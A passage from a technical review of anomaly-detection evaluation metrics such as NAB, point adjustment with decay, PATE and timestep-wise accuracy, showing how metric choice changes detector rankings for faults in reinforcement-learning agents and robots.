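Segment scores remove much of the random detector's advantage, because one hit no longer counts as 334 correct steps. The random detector averages 0.97 detections and 1.64 false runs per episode, which gives a segment precision of 0.37. But an always-on detector produces a single long run that overlaps the true interval, so its segment precision and recall are both perfect. The *composite* F1 prevents this perfect score by combining segment recall with per-step precision.

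The table gives F1 over many episodes with 166 clean and 334 anomalous steps:

| Version of F1 | Random alarms on 1% of steps | Alarm always on | One alarm, at the onset step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per step | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Point-adjusted | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Segment | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Composite | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The two useless detectors get composite scores of about 0.8, although the score looks robust in the right-hand column. Two thirds of all steps are anomalous, so even random alarms have a precision of 0.67. Researchers designed these scores for monitoring data in which anomalies usually take up a few per cent of the steps, so random alarms have much lower precision there.

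### The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark score

None of these versions of F1 distinguishes an alarm at the onset from one 300 steps later, apart from the rule with a time limit. The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB), which Lavin and Ahmad published in 2015, does so with a sigmoid curve. Each anomaly has a window, and the reward for an alarm depends on its position $r$, which runs from −1 at the start of the window to 0 at the end:

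$$S(r) = \frac{2}{1+e^{5r}} - 1.$$

Only the first alarm in a window adds to the score, so later alarms in that window have no effect. Every alarm step outside the windows has a penalty, which is small just after a window and approaches its full value further away. An alarm before the first window has the full penalty because no window precedes it. Each missed window adds a separate penalty. The final score rescales the total so that a detector that never alarms scores 0 and one that alarms at the start of every window, with no false alarms, scores 100.

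The weights come from one of three *application profiles*. The standard profile gives correct alarms and misses a weight of 1 each and false alarms a weight of 0.11. A second profile, for users who want few false alarms, doubles the false alarm weight to 0.22. A third, for users who want few misses, doubles the miss weight to 2.

Suppose the window covers the 334 steps after the onset. Under the standard profile, an alarm at the onset scores 100, one 50 steps later scores 99, and one 300 steps later scores 63. The score barely falls over the first half of the window, so a 50-step delay lowers it by less than one point, even if the agent crashed 30 steps after the onset. The penalty also depends on the length of the window. If the recording ended 60 steps after the onset, the same delay would lower the score to about 70.

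Random alarms also score well here. A detector that alarms at random on 1% of steps averages about 83, while a deliberate alarm that comes 300 steps late, with no false alarms, scores 63. Under the other two profiles, the random detector averages about 74 and 88. It scores well because it usually alarms early in the window and its one or two false alarms have little weight.

### Point adjustment with decay

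Gim and Min (2023), in *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay function*, keep point adjustment but reduce the credit for late alarms. They work at the internet company Kakao, where operators respond to the first alert, and they object to both standard point adjustment and PA%K. In one of their hypothetical cases, a detector raises a single alarm as soon as the anomaly begins. Point adjustment gives it an F1 of 1.0, but PA%K with K = 20 gives it only 0.25. In another, the alarm comes late but covers more than 20% of the anomaly, and both rules give it an F1 of 1.0.

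In their version, an interval of $L$ steps whose first alarm comes $D$ steps after onset counts as

$$L\,\delta^{D}$$

correctly detected steps, where the decay rate $\delta$ is at most 1. The credit lost to lateness counts against both recall and precision. With no false alarms, both therefore equal $\delta^D$, and so does F1. Alarms after the first one in the interval change nothing, early alarms are ordinary false positives, and a missed interval gets no credit.

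The score for a late alarm depends heavily on $\delta$. Gim and Min use 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.9, the credit halves about every seven steps, so an alarm 50 steps late scores 0.005, hardly better than a miss. At 0.99, the same alarm scores 0.61, and one 300 steps late scores 0.05. A designer who knows how quickly a fault causes harm could choose $\delta$ to match, but a value taken from another application may be far too harsh or too lenient.

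Gim and Min argue that the decay removes the overestimation, and their formulas support this for rare anomalies. If 5% of steps are anomalous and each anomalous interval lasts 500 steps, random scores at the best threshold reach an F1 of about 0.92 with point adjustment and 0.27 with decay at $\delta$ = 0.9. The decay does little to prevent overestimation in the agent test, where most steps are anomalous. A random detector with its alarm on for about two thirds of the steps reacts almost at once, and its F1 is about 0.82.

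### PATE and its buffer zones

Ghorbani, Reinders and Tax (2024), in *PATE* (Proximity-Aware Time series anomaly Evaluation), give partial credit to alarms just before or after an anomaly. Each alarm step inside the anomaly counts as one full true positive. In a *buffer zone* on either side, an alarm step counts partly as a true positive and partly as a false one. For a zone of $b$ steps after an anomaly that ends at step $n$, the true-positive share of an alarm at step $t$ is

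$$w(t) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{y}|t-y|}{\sum_{y}|(n+b)-y|},$$

where $y$ runs over all steps of the anomaly. The remaining $1-w(t)$ counts as a false positive. With a 20-step zone, an alarm one step after a ten-step anomaly gets 0.78, but one step after a 334-step anomaly it gets only 0.10, because it is far from most of the anomaly's steps.

PATE gives an early alarm partial credit only if the detector also raises an alarm during the anomaly; otherwise it counts the early alarm as false. It computes weighted precision and recall at every threshold, takes the area under the resulting curve, and averages over a range of buffer sizes when the right size is unknown.

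Repeated or continuous alarms raise the score, since each additional step flagged inside the anomaly adds to recall. Ghorbani and colleagues want the score to reward coverage, which makes sense for finding the extent of an anomaly in a recording but less sense for an alarm that stops a machine, where flagging one step is enough. A completely missed anomaly has no true positives and lowers recall.

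If an alarm stays on once it starts and every missed step has a weight of 1, recall is 1.00 with no delay, 0.85 with a delay of 50 steps and 0.10 with a delay of 300 steps. PATE uses its own weights for missed steps, so its exact values can differ.

For injected perturbations, the zone before the anomaly should have a length of zero, because nothing has changed before the onset and an earlier alarm can only be a coincidence. An early zone is more reasonable for robot failures, where the arm may hesitate before it drops something and annotators disagree about when the failure began. The zone after the anomaly serves no purpose if the fault lasts until the end of the episode.

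### Timestep-wise accuracy

In the FIPER study, Römer and colleagues propose a score for robot policies. Waiting until the last step before judging a run would probably give high accuracy, they point out, but no early warning. *Timestep-wise accuracy* (TWA) changes balanced accuracy so that a correctly flagged failure counts as $1-\text{DT}$ instead of 1, where DT is the normalised detection time. If $\overline{\text{DT}}$ is its average over the flagged failures, then

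$$\text{TWA} = \tfrac12\big(\text{TPR}\,(1-\overline{\text{DT}}) + \text{TNR}\big) = \text{BalAcc} - \tfrac12\,\text{TPR}\cdot\overline{\text{DT}}.$$

The last term can't be negative, so TWA can never exceed balanced accuracy.

TWA counts only the first alarm in a run. A missed failure scores 0, and a false alarm in a successful run lowers the score by the same amount at any step. A detector that does no better than chance, flagging failed and successful runs equally often, can't score above 0.5 as long as failed runs are no longer than successful ones.

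However, like normalised detection time, it measures time from the start of the run. In a 500-step run that starts to fail at step 166, an alarm at the onset counts as only 0.67. Delays of 50 and 300 steps reduce this to 0.57 and 0.07. An alarm at step 0 counts as 1.

TWA can also favour the slower of two equally accurate detectors. On PushT, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, STAC and action-chunk entropy both had a balanced accuracy of 0.71. STAC's average detection time was 0.52, against 0.31 for action-chunk entropy, yet STAC had the higher TWA, 0.58 against 0.56. Under the TWA formula, these figures imply that STAC flagged about half of the failed runs and action-chunk entropy at least 90%. Lateness reduces the credit only for failures that a detector catches, so the reduction applied to fewer of STAC's runs. STAC also left successful runs alone far more often, and the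 credit for those is never reduced.

TWA and balanced accuracy can differ substantially. In their 2026 study of instruction-following robots, Römer and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.72 for their own method and 0.62 for a competing one. The TWA scores were 0.60 and 0.58, so their method led by 0.10 in balanced accuracy but by only 0.02 in TWA.

The table collects the scores for an alarm in the 500-step episode, with no false alarms:

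| Score | Delay 0 | Delay 50 | Delay 300 | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-adjusted F1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| NAB, standard profile (out of 100) | 100 | 99 | 63 | 0 |
| Decay, $\delta$ = 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Decay, $\delta$ = 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0 |
| PATE-style recall, alarm stays on | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Value of one failed run in TWA | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0 |

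A delay of 50 steps is therefore anything from perfect to worthless, depending on the score and its settings.

### Tests with random detectors

Yang and colleagues tested how well 22 scores, including variants, separate real detectors from random ones. They generated artificial series of 5,000 to 50,000 steps, with 5% to 20% of the steps anomalous. The real detectors were three trained forecasting models. The random ones placed about the right number of alarms, either independently or in clusters. For each score, Yang and colleagues computed an AUROC for separating the two groups' results. They also made predictions gradually worse and checked whether the score fell accordingly.

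| Score | AUROC, real against random | Average for real detectors | Average for random detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment F1 | 1.000 | 0.393 | 0.046 |
| Point adjustment with a time limit | 0.997 | 0.675 | 0.426 |
| PA%K | 0.966 | 0.558 | 0.216 |
| PATE, F1 version | 0.954 | 0.328 | 0.100 |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 0.784 | 0.702 | 0.664 |
| NAB | 0.611 | 0.646 | 0.491 |

NAB did worst, with a rank correlation of only 0.049 between its scores and the quality of the predictions. The test may be unfair to NAB, because its weights suit detectors that rarely raise alarms. The random detectors raised alarms on 5% to 20% of steps, which means hundreds of false alarms in each series, and NAB penalizes every one. The result for point adjustment is easier to accept because it agrees with the theory and with the findings of Kim and colleagues.

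Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, asked a harder question: can a random detector match a good one? The main test used 250 series from the UCR Anomaly Archive, each with a single anomaly that typically covers 0.34% of the steps. Lyu compared random detectors with the best of six real ones and counted the series on which they reached at least 90% of its score. The count depended on how many random attempts Lyu made before keeping the best:

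| Score | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (closeness of alarms to the anomaly) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC per step | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| AUPRC per step | 2% | 5% | 8% |

None of the newer scores reached Lyu's limit of 25% of series with one attempt, but point-adjusted F1 reached it almost immediately. Reporting the best of several random seeds is a real risk in machine learning, so Lyu recommends reporting single runs or stating the number of attempts, and prefers scores based on precision and recall.

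The preference for AUPRC over AUROC doesn't apply to injected perturbations. Random detectors get a low AUPRC in Lyu's test because very few steps are anomalous, which makes the chance level tiny. In an OOD-RL-Bench episode, the chance level is about 0.67. The high AUROCs in Lyu's test probably came from the detectors that were random walks. With about 100 anomalous steps, independent random scores would rarely give an AUROC more than 0.06 away from 0.5. A random walk drifts, so if it happens to be high during the only anomaly, its AUROC is high too. Averaging over many episodes would make high AUROCs by chance much rarer.

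### DQE and the search for formal requirements

*DQE* (Detection Quality Evaluation; Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) starts with small cases in which existing scores rank detectors wrongly. In one, the first detector covers a single anomaly and misses the others, while the second briefly flags every anomaly. The first scores higher on both ordinary F1 (0.33 against 0.05) and PATE (0.64 against 0.56). In another, two detectors raise false alarms of the same total length, but one detector's alarms come together and the other's are scattered. Both get a PATE of 0.21, although the scattered alarms would interrupt an operator more often. PATE also increases at first, from 0.70 to 0.73, as an alarm extends further beyond the anomaly.

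DQE divides the time around each anomaly into three regions. Inside the anomaly, any alarm earns 1 and no alarm earns 0. Far from it, the score falls with the total burden of false alarms and with how randomly they are spread. In a near-miss region of length $\ell$ on either side, the score is

$$\left(1-\frac{a}{\ell}\right)\left(1-\frac{b}{\ell}\right)\left(1-\frac{c}{\ell}\right),$$

where $a$ is the gap between the anomaly and the closest alarm, $b$ the average distance of the alarms and $c$ their total duration. With $\ell$ = 40, a single alarm that starts 14 steps before the onset and ends 10 steps before it has $a$ = 10, $b$ = 12 and $c$ = 4, which gives 0.47. DQE then combines the results over the full range of thresholds. In the two comparisons above, it prefers the detector that finds every anomaly (1.00 to 0.20) and the one with fewer separate false alarms (0.68 to 0.54).

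A serious weakness of DQE is that it ignores delay when an agent's fault lasts until the end of the episode. An alarm anywhere in the fault interval earns the full score of 1, so delays of 0, 50 and 300 steps score the same, as they do under point adjustment. DQE also sets its default near-miss region to half the period of a repeating signal, but many episodes have no repeating signal. Li and colleagues chose the cases that motivate DQE, so its success on them is weak evidence that it would do better elsewhere.

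*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025), which appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2026, uses proofs instead of such cases. It compares pairs of detector outputs in which one should clearly score higher and turns these judgements into formal properties covering accuracy, redundant alarms and timing. The properties form two sets of nine, the second stricter than the first. Of 37 existing scores, most satisfy only a few properties and none satisfies all. The paper constructs two new scores, LARM and ALARM, that provably satisfy the two sets.

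A proof of this kind can rule out a score that contradicts an obvious judgement, even though a test on data may never reveal the contradiction. It can't show that the listed properties suit a particular machine. LARM and ALARM also have adjustable settings for different applications, so users must still decide how much a step of delay matters compared with a false alarm.

### One number or several?

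Sørbø and Ruocco argue that ranking detectors objectively requires a single number. They treat using several measures to see where a detector does well as a separate task, performance analysis. Fixing a single number in advance also makes it harder for researchers to pick whichever measure favours their own detector. Automatic tuning also requires a single number. In the FIPER study, Römer and colleagues used TWA to choose the scoring window length and threshold type for every detector they compared.

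The main argument against a single score is that its weights imply a trade-off that perhaps nobody chose. Under NAB's standard profile, an alarm 300 steps late lowers the score about as much as seven false alarm steps before the onset. Under TWA, if two detectors have equal false alarm rates, one that catches every failure 40% of the way through the run gets the same score as one that catches only 75% of failures, but 20% of the way through. The first detector is clearly better if a late alarm still prevents an accident, while the second is better if only early alarms do.

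The choice of threshold for FIPER shows how such weights can affect a comparison. The per-step threshold had a TWA of 0.65 and the band 0.62, although both had a balanced accuracy of 0.78. The per-step threshold flags 19 percentage points more of the failed runs, and sooner, but also 19 points more of the successful ones. TWA gives failed and successful runs equal weight in total, as if half of all runs failed. If only 10 runs in 100 fail, the per-step threshold catches about two more failures and interrupts about 17 more successful runs. An operator might accept those extra interruptions for a surgical robot but not for one that stacks blocks.

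A combined score is a reasonable target for tuning when its weights come from a stated cost, as in the expected-cost formula, and from a realistic failure rate. Reporting the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the delays alongside it takes little extra work and lets users with other priorities rank the detectors themselves.

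## How does the choice of metric change which detector looks best?

In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM has both the best AUROC of the eight detectors and the longest delay. Mittag and colleagues report three measures, each averaged over the nine perturbations:

| Detector | Matched-time AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
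| KDE density | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

A rank correlation measures how far two such columns agree. Rank the $n$ detectors from best to worst on each measure, and let $d$ be the difference between a detector's two ranks. Then

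$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

which is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Mittag and colleagues don't report rank correlations, but the table is enough to calculate them. For AUROC and delay, $\sum d^2$ = 88 and $\rho$ is about −0.05, so the order by AUROC gives no hint of the order by delay. For AUROC and FPR at 95% TPR, only Mahalanobis distance and Lyapunov divergence swap places, and $\rho$ is about 0.98.

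AUROC and FPR at 95% TPR agree closely, as expected, since both compare the same scores after onset with the same clean scores and neither uses the detector's alarm threshold. Reporting both therefore adds little evidence for a paper's ranking of detectors.

The correlation of −0.05 depends heavily on one detector, PEDM, which contributes 49 of the 88 in the sum of squared rank differences. Without it, $\rho$ rises to 0.43. With only eight detectors, a correlation would have to be above about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so the table can't show whether AUROC and delay are related in general. It does show that a detector can rank first on one metric and last on the other.

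### The perturbations behind the averages

In four of the nine perturbations, the detector with the highest AUROC also has the shortest delay or ties for it. The other five are:

| Perturbation | Highest AUROC | Its delay | Fastest detector | Its delay | Its AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck actuator | KDE density, 0.919 | 45.3 | Mahalanobis distance | 32.1 | 0.889 |
| Dynamics scaling | PEDM, 0.927 | 297.3 | Time-series features | 26.9 | 0.899 |
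| Gradual drift | PEDM, 0.869 | 326.1 | Time-series features | 81.3 | 0.799 |
| Observation delay | PEDM, 0.697 | 322.8 | Time-series features | 72.6 | 0.533 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | PEDM, 0.636 | 334.0 | CUSUM | 145.9 | 0.470 |

Dynamics scaling shows most clearly how the choice of metric changes which detector looks best. PEDM's AUROC is only 0.028 higher than that of time-series features, but time-series features raise the alarm 270 steps sooner, so few operators would prefer PEDM on those figures.

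In the last two rows, the shortest delays are probably due to false alarms. CUSUM's AUROC is below chance on action-conditioned dynamics, so most of its alarms after onset would probably have occurred without the fault. The same is likely true of time-series features on observation delay. When all the detectors can barely detect a fault, the one that raises false alarms most often has the shortest delay.

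### Why PEDM is slow

In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM's alarm threshold is its highest score on any held-out clean transition, while most other detectors use a high percentile of their clean scores. Mittag and colleagues explain that many of PEDM's scores after onset exceed the clean scores from the same steps but stay below that threshold until late in the episode.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that clean scores are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a fault raises the mean to 2. The AUROC is 0.92, close to PEDM's on dynamics scaling. The delay depends on the threshold:

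| Threshold | Anomalous steps with the alarm on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64, the 95th percentile of clean scores | 64% | Mean delay of 0.6 steps |
| 3.4, which one clean score in 3,000 exceeds | 8% | Mean delay of 11 steps |
| 6, the score of one unusually hard landing | 0.003% | No alarm in 99% of episodes |

A single extreme score in the held-out data is enough to produce the result in the third row, and leaves the AUROC practically unchanged. Unlike a percentile, which stabilizes, a maximum also tends to rise as the designer collects more clean data, because each new episode may contain a more extreme score. More clean data would therefore make a detector with PEDM's rule slower.

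PEDM's own results support this explanation. For one of the nine perturbations, its FPR at 95% TPR averages 0.008. A threshold that catches 95% of the 334 steps after onset misses at most 16 of them, so the first alarm would come at most 16 steps late, and the alarm would be on for less than 1% of the matching clean steps. Yet PEDM's mean delay is at least 115.0 steps on every perturbation. The comparison makes PEDM look somewhat better than it would in practice, because the benchmark computes this threshold separately for each episode from that episode's scores, while an operator has to fix one threshold in advance.

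The same calculation is less favourable on dynamics scaling, where PEDM's FPR at 95% TPR is 0.170, so catching 95% of the anomalous steps would also set off the alarm on 17% of the clean ones. A higher threshold, up to the highest clean score, might still give a prompt alarm, since an operator needs only one, but the published figures don't show how long the delay would be.

### PEDM with a different threshold

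In the ACTI study, the same research group set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores, and its delay fell to 12.5 steps. The table shows the eight detectors that appear in both studies, with the results that Mittag and colleagues report for the later one:

| Detector | AUROC, ACTI study | Delay, ACTI study | Delay, OOD-RL-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.917 | 12.5 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 38.9 | 49.2 |
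| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 27.1 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 30.7 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 53.1 | 108.9 |
| CUSUM | 0.740 | 182.5 | 145.5 |
| KDE density | 0.715 | 47.2 | 163.1 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 225.3 | 261.6 |

PEDM is now first on both measures, and the rank correlation between AUROC and delay is about 0.86. PEDM's delay fell by a factor of 22. None of the other detectors' delays fell by more than a factor of five, and CUSUM's rose, which gives a rough idea of how much easier the second set of tests was.

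The ACTI study changed more than the threshold. It uses six environments instead of one and ten policies per environment instead of one, averages its results over four perturbations instead of nine, and has five levels of severity. It also adds small random disturbances to the agent's actions in every run.

PEDM's delays in OOD-RL-Bench limit how much the perturbations and environments can explain. Its nine delays add up to about 2,447 steps, of which observation delay, dynamics scaling, action-conditioned dynamics and gradual drift account for 1,280. The other 1,167 steps come from correlation break and the four perturbations that are also in the ACTI averages. No delay can be longer than 334 steps, and PEDM's shortest is 115, so its mean over those four perturbations must be between 208 and 263 steps.

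The ACTI study gives each of its six environments equal weight, so PEDM's mean delay on LunarLander was at most about 75 steps, even if it raised the alarm instantly in the other five. PEDM's delay therefore fell by nearly two thirds or more on the same simulated lander with the same four kinds of fault.

Severity is unlikely to explain the difference, because the ACTI averages include weak faults, which should lengthen the delay. The policies, the random disturbances and how PEDM was fitted may also contribute. The threshold rule is the best available explanation, but neither study changed it while keeping everything else the same. Applying a percentile threshold to PEDM's scores on the original OOD-RL-Bench episodes would isolate the rule's effect.

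### PEDM against DEXTER

PEDM has a similar reversal in the earlier tests by Nasvytis and colleagues. They compared PEDM and DEXTER on five kinds of fault, each in a minor and a severe version, on Cartpole and on Reacher, the simulated arm. The AUROCs belong to PEDM and DEXTER, and the detection times to their summing versions, PEDM+C and DEXTER+C. In 16 of the 20 cases, the detector with the higher AUROC also has the faster summing version. The table shows the four exceptions and, in the first row, a case where the measures agree:

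| Fault | AUROC: PEDM | AUROC: DEXTER | Steps: PEDM+C | Steps: DEXTER+C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, severe action scaling | 0.94 | 0.64 | 1.7 | 50.4 |
| Reacher, severe action scaling | 0.95 | 0.69 | 196.6 | 53.3 |
| Reacher, severe action offset | 0.98 | 0.66 | 192.3 | 65.6 |
| Reacher, severe external force | 0.98 | 0.69 | 200.8 | 55.2 |
| Cartpole, minor action offset | 0.82 | 0.76 | 200.0 | 44.0 |

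For severe action scaling, PEDM's AUROC is almost the same on Cartpole and Reacher, but PEDM+C takes more than 100 times as long to raise the alarm on Reacher as on Cartpole. An AUROC of 0.95 can evidently occur with either a nearly immediate alarm or almost no alarm.

Nasvytis and colleagues write that DEXTER and DEXTER+C generally do better on minor faults, and PEDM and PEDM+C on severe ones. On Reacher, a robot arm task, PEDM has the higher AUROC for four of the five severe faults, but PEDM+C is faster for only one of them. Someone who needs a prompt alarm for severe faults on a robot arm would therefore prefer DEXTER+C.

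The paper reports the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, which may be part of the explanation. This gives a detector equal credit whether its scores rise or fall after the fault, but PEDM+C and DEXTER+C respond only to rising scores. If severe action scaling made Reacher's movements easier to predict and PEDM's scores fell, an ordinary AUROC of 0.05 would appear as 0.95, while PEDM+C would have no increase to add up. The paper doesn't report whether scores rose or fell for each fault.

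The other possible explanation is the threshold. PEDM+C and DEXTER+C both target a false alarm in 1% of clean episodes. Comparing delays at a shared target is much better than comparing them at unrelated thresholds. But the target only controls how many held-out clean episodes have a running sum above the threshold, not how large the threshold has to be.

Suppose a fault shifts the scores by 2.33 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. If clean scores are independent, limiting false alarms to 1% of 200-step episodes requires a threshold of about 36, which the sum reaches about 16 steps after the fault. Now suppose the average clean score also varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.5, perhaps because some target positions require harder movements. These offsets add up over 200 steps, so meeting the same 1% target requires a threshold of about 235, which increases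 the delay to about 100 steps. The AUROC within each episode is still 0.95, and even a pooled AUROC would be 0.93.

The target also doesn't guarantee the same false alarm rate in use. The running sum resets at zero during testing but not during calibration (see the section on false alarms). With independent scores, this roughly doubles the rate, from 1% to 2%. Drift makes the problem much worse. If clean scores average half a standard deviation below the overall mean in the first 100 steps and half a standard deviation above it in the next 100, the calibration sum falls and then climbs back to about zero. The test-time sum can't fall below zero, so it climbs to about 50, and more than 90% of clean episodes would have a false alarm.

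PEDM's clean scores drifted in both null tests from 2026, while DEXTER's didn't show significant drift in the one test that included it. If their scores behaved similarly here, PEDM+C would have more false alarms than DEXTER+C under the same nominal target. But this drift would also make PEDM+C detect sooner, so it can't explain the long delays on Reacher.

### ACTI and its forward-only version

In the ACTI study, two versions of the same detector are almost equal on AUROC but differ on delay. ACTI-Forward leaves out ACTI's reverse model but keeps the same calibration and smoothing. Mittag and colleagues chose this comparison before seeing any detector results:

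| Measure | ACTI minus ACTI-Forward | 95% interval | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-time AUROC | −0.002 | −0.004 to 0.001 | 0.42 |
| FPR at 95% TPR | 0.006 | 0.000 to 0.011 | 0.29 |
| Matched-time AUPRC | −0.004 | −0.005 to −0.002 | 0.008 |
| Detection delay | 2.2 steps | 1.4 to 3.2 steps | 0.00003 |

AUROC alone gives no reason to prefer either ACTI or ACTI-Forward. ACTI-Forward does better on both AUPRC and delay, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it. The difference in AUPRC is too small to matter much in practice. The difference in delay is more useful, because ACTI-Forward is about a fifth faster than ACTI, whose mean delay is 11.1 steps. ACTI-Forward also needs one model instead of two.

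A detector can detect faults sooner without improving its AUROC because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a detector averages its last 20 scores and raises the alarm when the average is 1 above its clean level. If a fault raises each score by 4, the average reaches the threshold at the fifth anomalous step. If the fault raises each score by 10, the average reaches it at the second. Once the window is full of anomalous scores, both averages are far above the clean ones, so the two AUROCs are nearly equal. A stronger response to the fault may be why ACTI-Forward is faster, although the study doesn't test this.

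The main ranking puts ACTI first, but it leaves out ACTI-Forward, which the study treats as a control. Based on the differences above, ACTI-Forward would have an AUROC of about 0.960 and a delay of about 8.9 steps, which would put it first on both.

### More smoothing, higher AUROC and a later alarm

The choice of smoothing window has a larger effect than the choice between ACTI and ACTI-Forward. At the middle severity, Mittag and colleagues find that averaging ACTI's scores over 20 steps raises its AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but also lengthens its delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. A researcher would therefore choose the 20-step window to maximize AUROC but no smoothing to minimize delay.

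The extra delay barely changes AUROC. Four more steps scored at chance, out of the roughly 667 after the onset in a 1,000-step episode, lower it by only about 0.003. Smoothing can improve the ranking of nearly all the other steps, which easily outweighs that loss. But for an agent that crashes five steps after a fault, four extra steps of delay would matter far more than the 0.040 gain in AUROC.

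The gain is also smaller than a simple noise model predicts. If the errors in ACTI's scores were independent from step to step, averaging 20 scores would raise the AUROC from 0.929 to almost exactly 1. It rose only to 0.969, which suggests that much of the remaining error comes from longer stretches, or whole episodes, in which the fault barely affects the score and a longer window would help little.

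Mittag and colleagues tested windows of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps and report that a window of 5 keeps most of the accuracy with a shorter delay. They fixed the window at 20 before the main comparison, so they did not choose it afterwards to improve ACTI's ranking.

### The mix of perturbations

The threshold rule and the smoothing window are part of the detector, and an operator can change both. The rankings also depend on three choices in the experiment's design: which faults to include, what to count as one unit, and how to record a miss.

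The choice of faults decides whether PEDM or time-series features has the higher AUROC in OOD-RL-Bench. The published averages of Mittag and colleagues are enough to split the nine perturbations into two groups:

| Perturbations | PEDM: AUROC | Time-series features: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Observation delay, dynamics scaling, action-conditioned dynamics, gradual drift | 0.782 | 0.680 |
| The other five | 0.947 | 0.966 |
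| All nine | 0.874 | 0.839 |

Without the first group, time-series features would lead on AUROC as well as on delay, and PEDM's apparent reversal would be much less striking. PEDM's delay would still be long, averaging about 233 steps over the other five perturbations, compared with about 7 for time-series features.

The ACTI study shows the same pattern on LunarLander, with ten policies instead of one. Time-series features have a higher AUROC than PEDM on the four perturbations in the study's main averages (0.913 to 0.885), but PEDM leads on dynamics scaling (0.790 to 0.723) and observation delay (0.733 to 0.514). PEDM's first place in OOD-RL-Bench therefore depends on the benchmark including faults that are hard to detect from single readings.

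The ranking of detectors can also change between environments for the same fault. DEXTER+C has an AUROC of 0.570 for observation delay on LunarLander, well behind PEDM. On Breakout, Mittag and colleagues report 0.720 for DEXTER+C, the highest of the fifteen detectors, and 0.540 for PEDM.

Fault severity has a similar effect. At the weakest of the five levels in the ACTI study, ACTI's AUROC is 0.923 and PEDM's is 0.827. At the strongest levels, the gap shrinks to between 0.01 and 0.02. From the middle level up, ACTI+O is slightly ahead of ACTI. On a benchmark with only severe faults, the leading detectors would have scored nearly the same, and a different one would have ranked first.

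### Units and misses

DEXTER and DEXTER+C show how the unit used to count false alarms can affect a comparison. In the ACTI study, they score about equally well on both AUROC (0.905 for DEXTER and 0.900 for DEXTER+C) and AUPRC (0.890 and 0.904). But DEXTER+C's detection delay is almost three times as long, at least partly because its false alarm limit applies to episodes, while DEXTER's applies to steps.

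Counting delay in steps also gives long episodes more influence over the average. A miss counts as about 667 steps in four of the six ACTI environments and 333 in the other two. Missing 10% of the faults in one of the long environments adds 11 steps to a detector's overall mean, as much as ACTI's whole mean delay. The same miss rate on LunarLander adds less than 6. AUROC has the same range in every environment, so mean delay and mean AUROC effectively weight the environments differently.

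Delay measured in steps also leaves out computing time. Mittag and colleagues found that PEDM takes about 0.2 milliseconds to score one transition and ACTI about 0.002. A robot that acts 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds per step, so that difference hardly matters. DEXTER takes about 18 milliseconds in a typical environment and 117 on Breakout's larger observations. At 50 steps a second on Breakout, it would fall further behind with every step, so its delay in seconds would grow throughout the episode.

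The way misses are counted can't explain PEDM's long delay on dynamics scaling in OOD-RL-Bench. Its average is consistent with at most 17 misses in 20 episodes, and even then the other three alarms would have taken about 89 steps on average. Time-series features average 26.9 steps with any misses included, so PEDM is slower whether or not the averages include misses. By the same reasoning, PEDM's average over detected cases is at least 110 steps for observation delay and 176 for gradual drift.

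The Reacher result is less certain because Nasvytis and colleagues score a miss as a delay of the maximum episode length, about 200 steps. PEDM+C's average delay of 196.6 steps could mean that it raised the alarm after one step in about 2% of episodes and missed the rest. In that case, averaging over only the correct detections would give PEDM+C a delay of one step and make it look much faster than DEXTER+C.

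### Where the measures agree

When sensor faults are large, the same detector does best on every measure. Mittag and colleagues find that for Gaussian noise, feature dropout and correlation break, time-series features have an AUROC of at least 0.998, an FPR at 95% TPR of 0.000 and a mean delay of less than one step. For the regime switch, KDE density has the highest AUROC, at 0.997, and both KDE density and Mahalanobis distance raise the alarm at the step where the switch begins.

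The same detector has the best AUROC and the best FPR at 95% TPR for eight of the nine perturbations. The exception is action-conditioned dynamics, where time-series features have a lower FPR than PEDM (0.764 against 0.876) but an AUROC of 0.489, slightly below chance. Neither detector would be much use there, so the disagreement matters little in practice.

The metrics also broadly agree in the ACTI study. ACTI ranks first of the fifteen detectors on AUROC, FPR at 95% TPR and delay, although it leads forward reconstruction error and PEDM by less than 1.5 steps on delay. Across the fifteen, the rank correlation is about 0.80 between AUROC and delay and 0.96 between AUROC and FPR at 95% TPR. DEXTER+C's ranks differ the most, at seventh on AUROC and thirteenth on delay.

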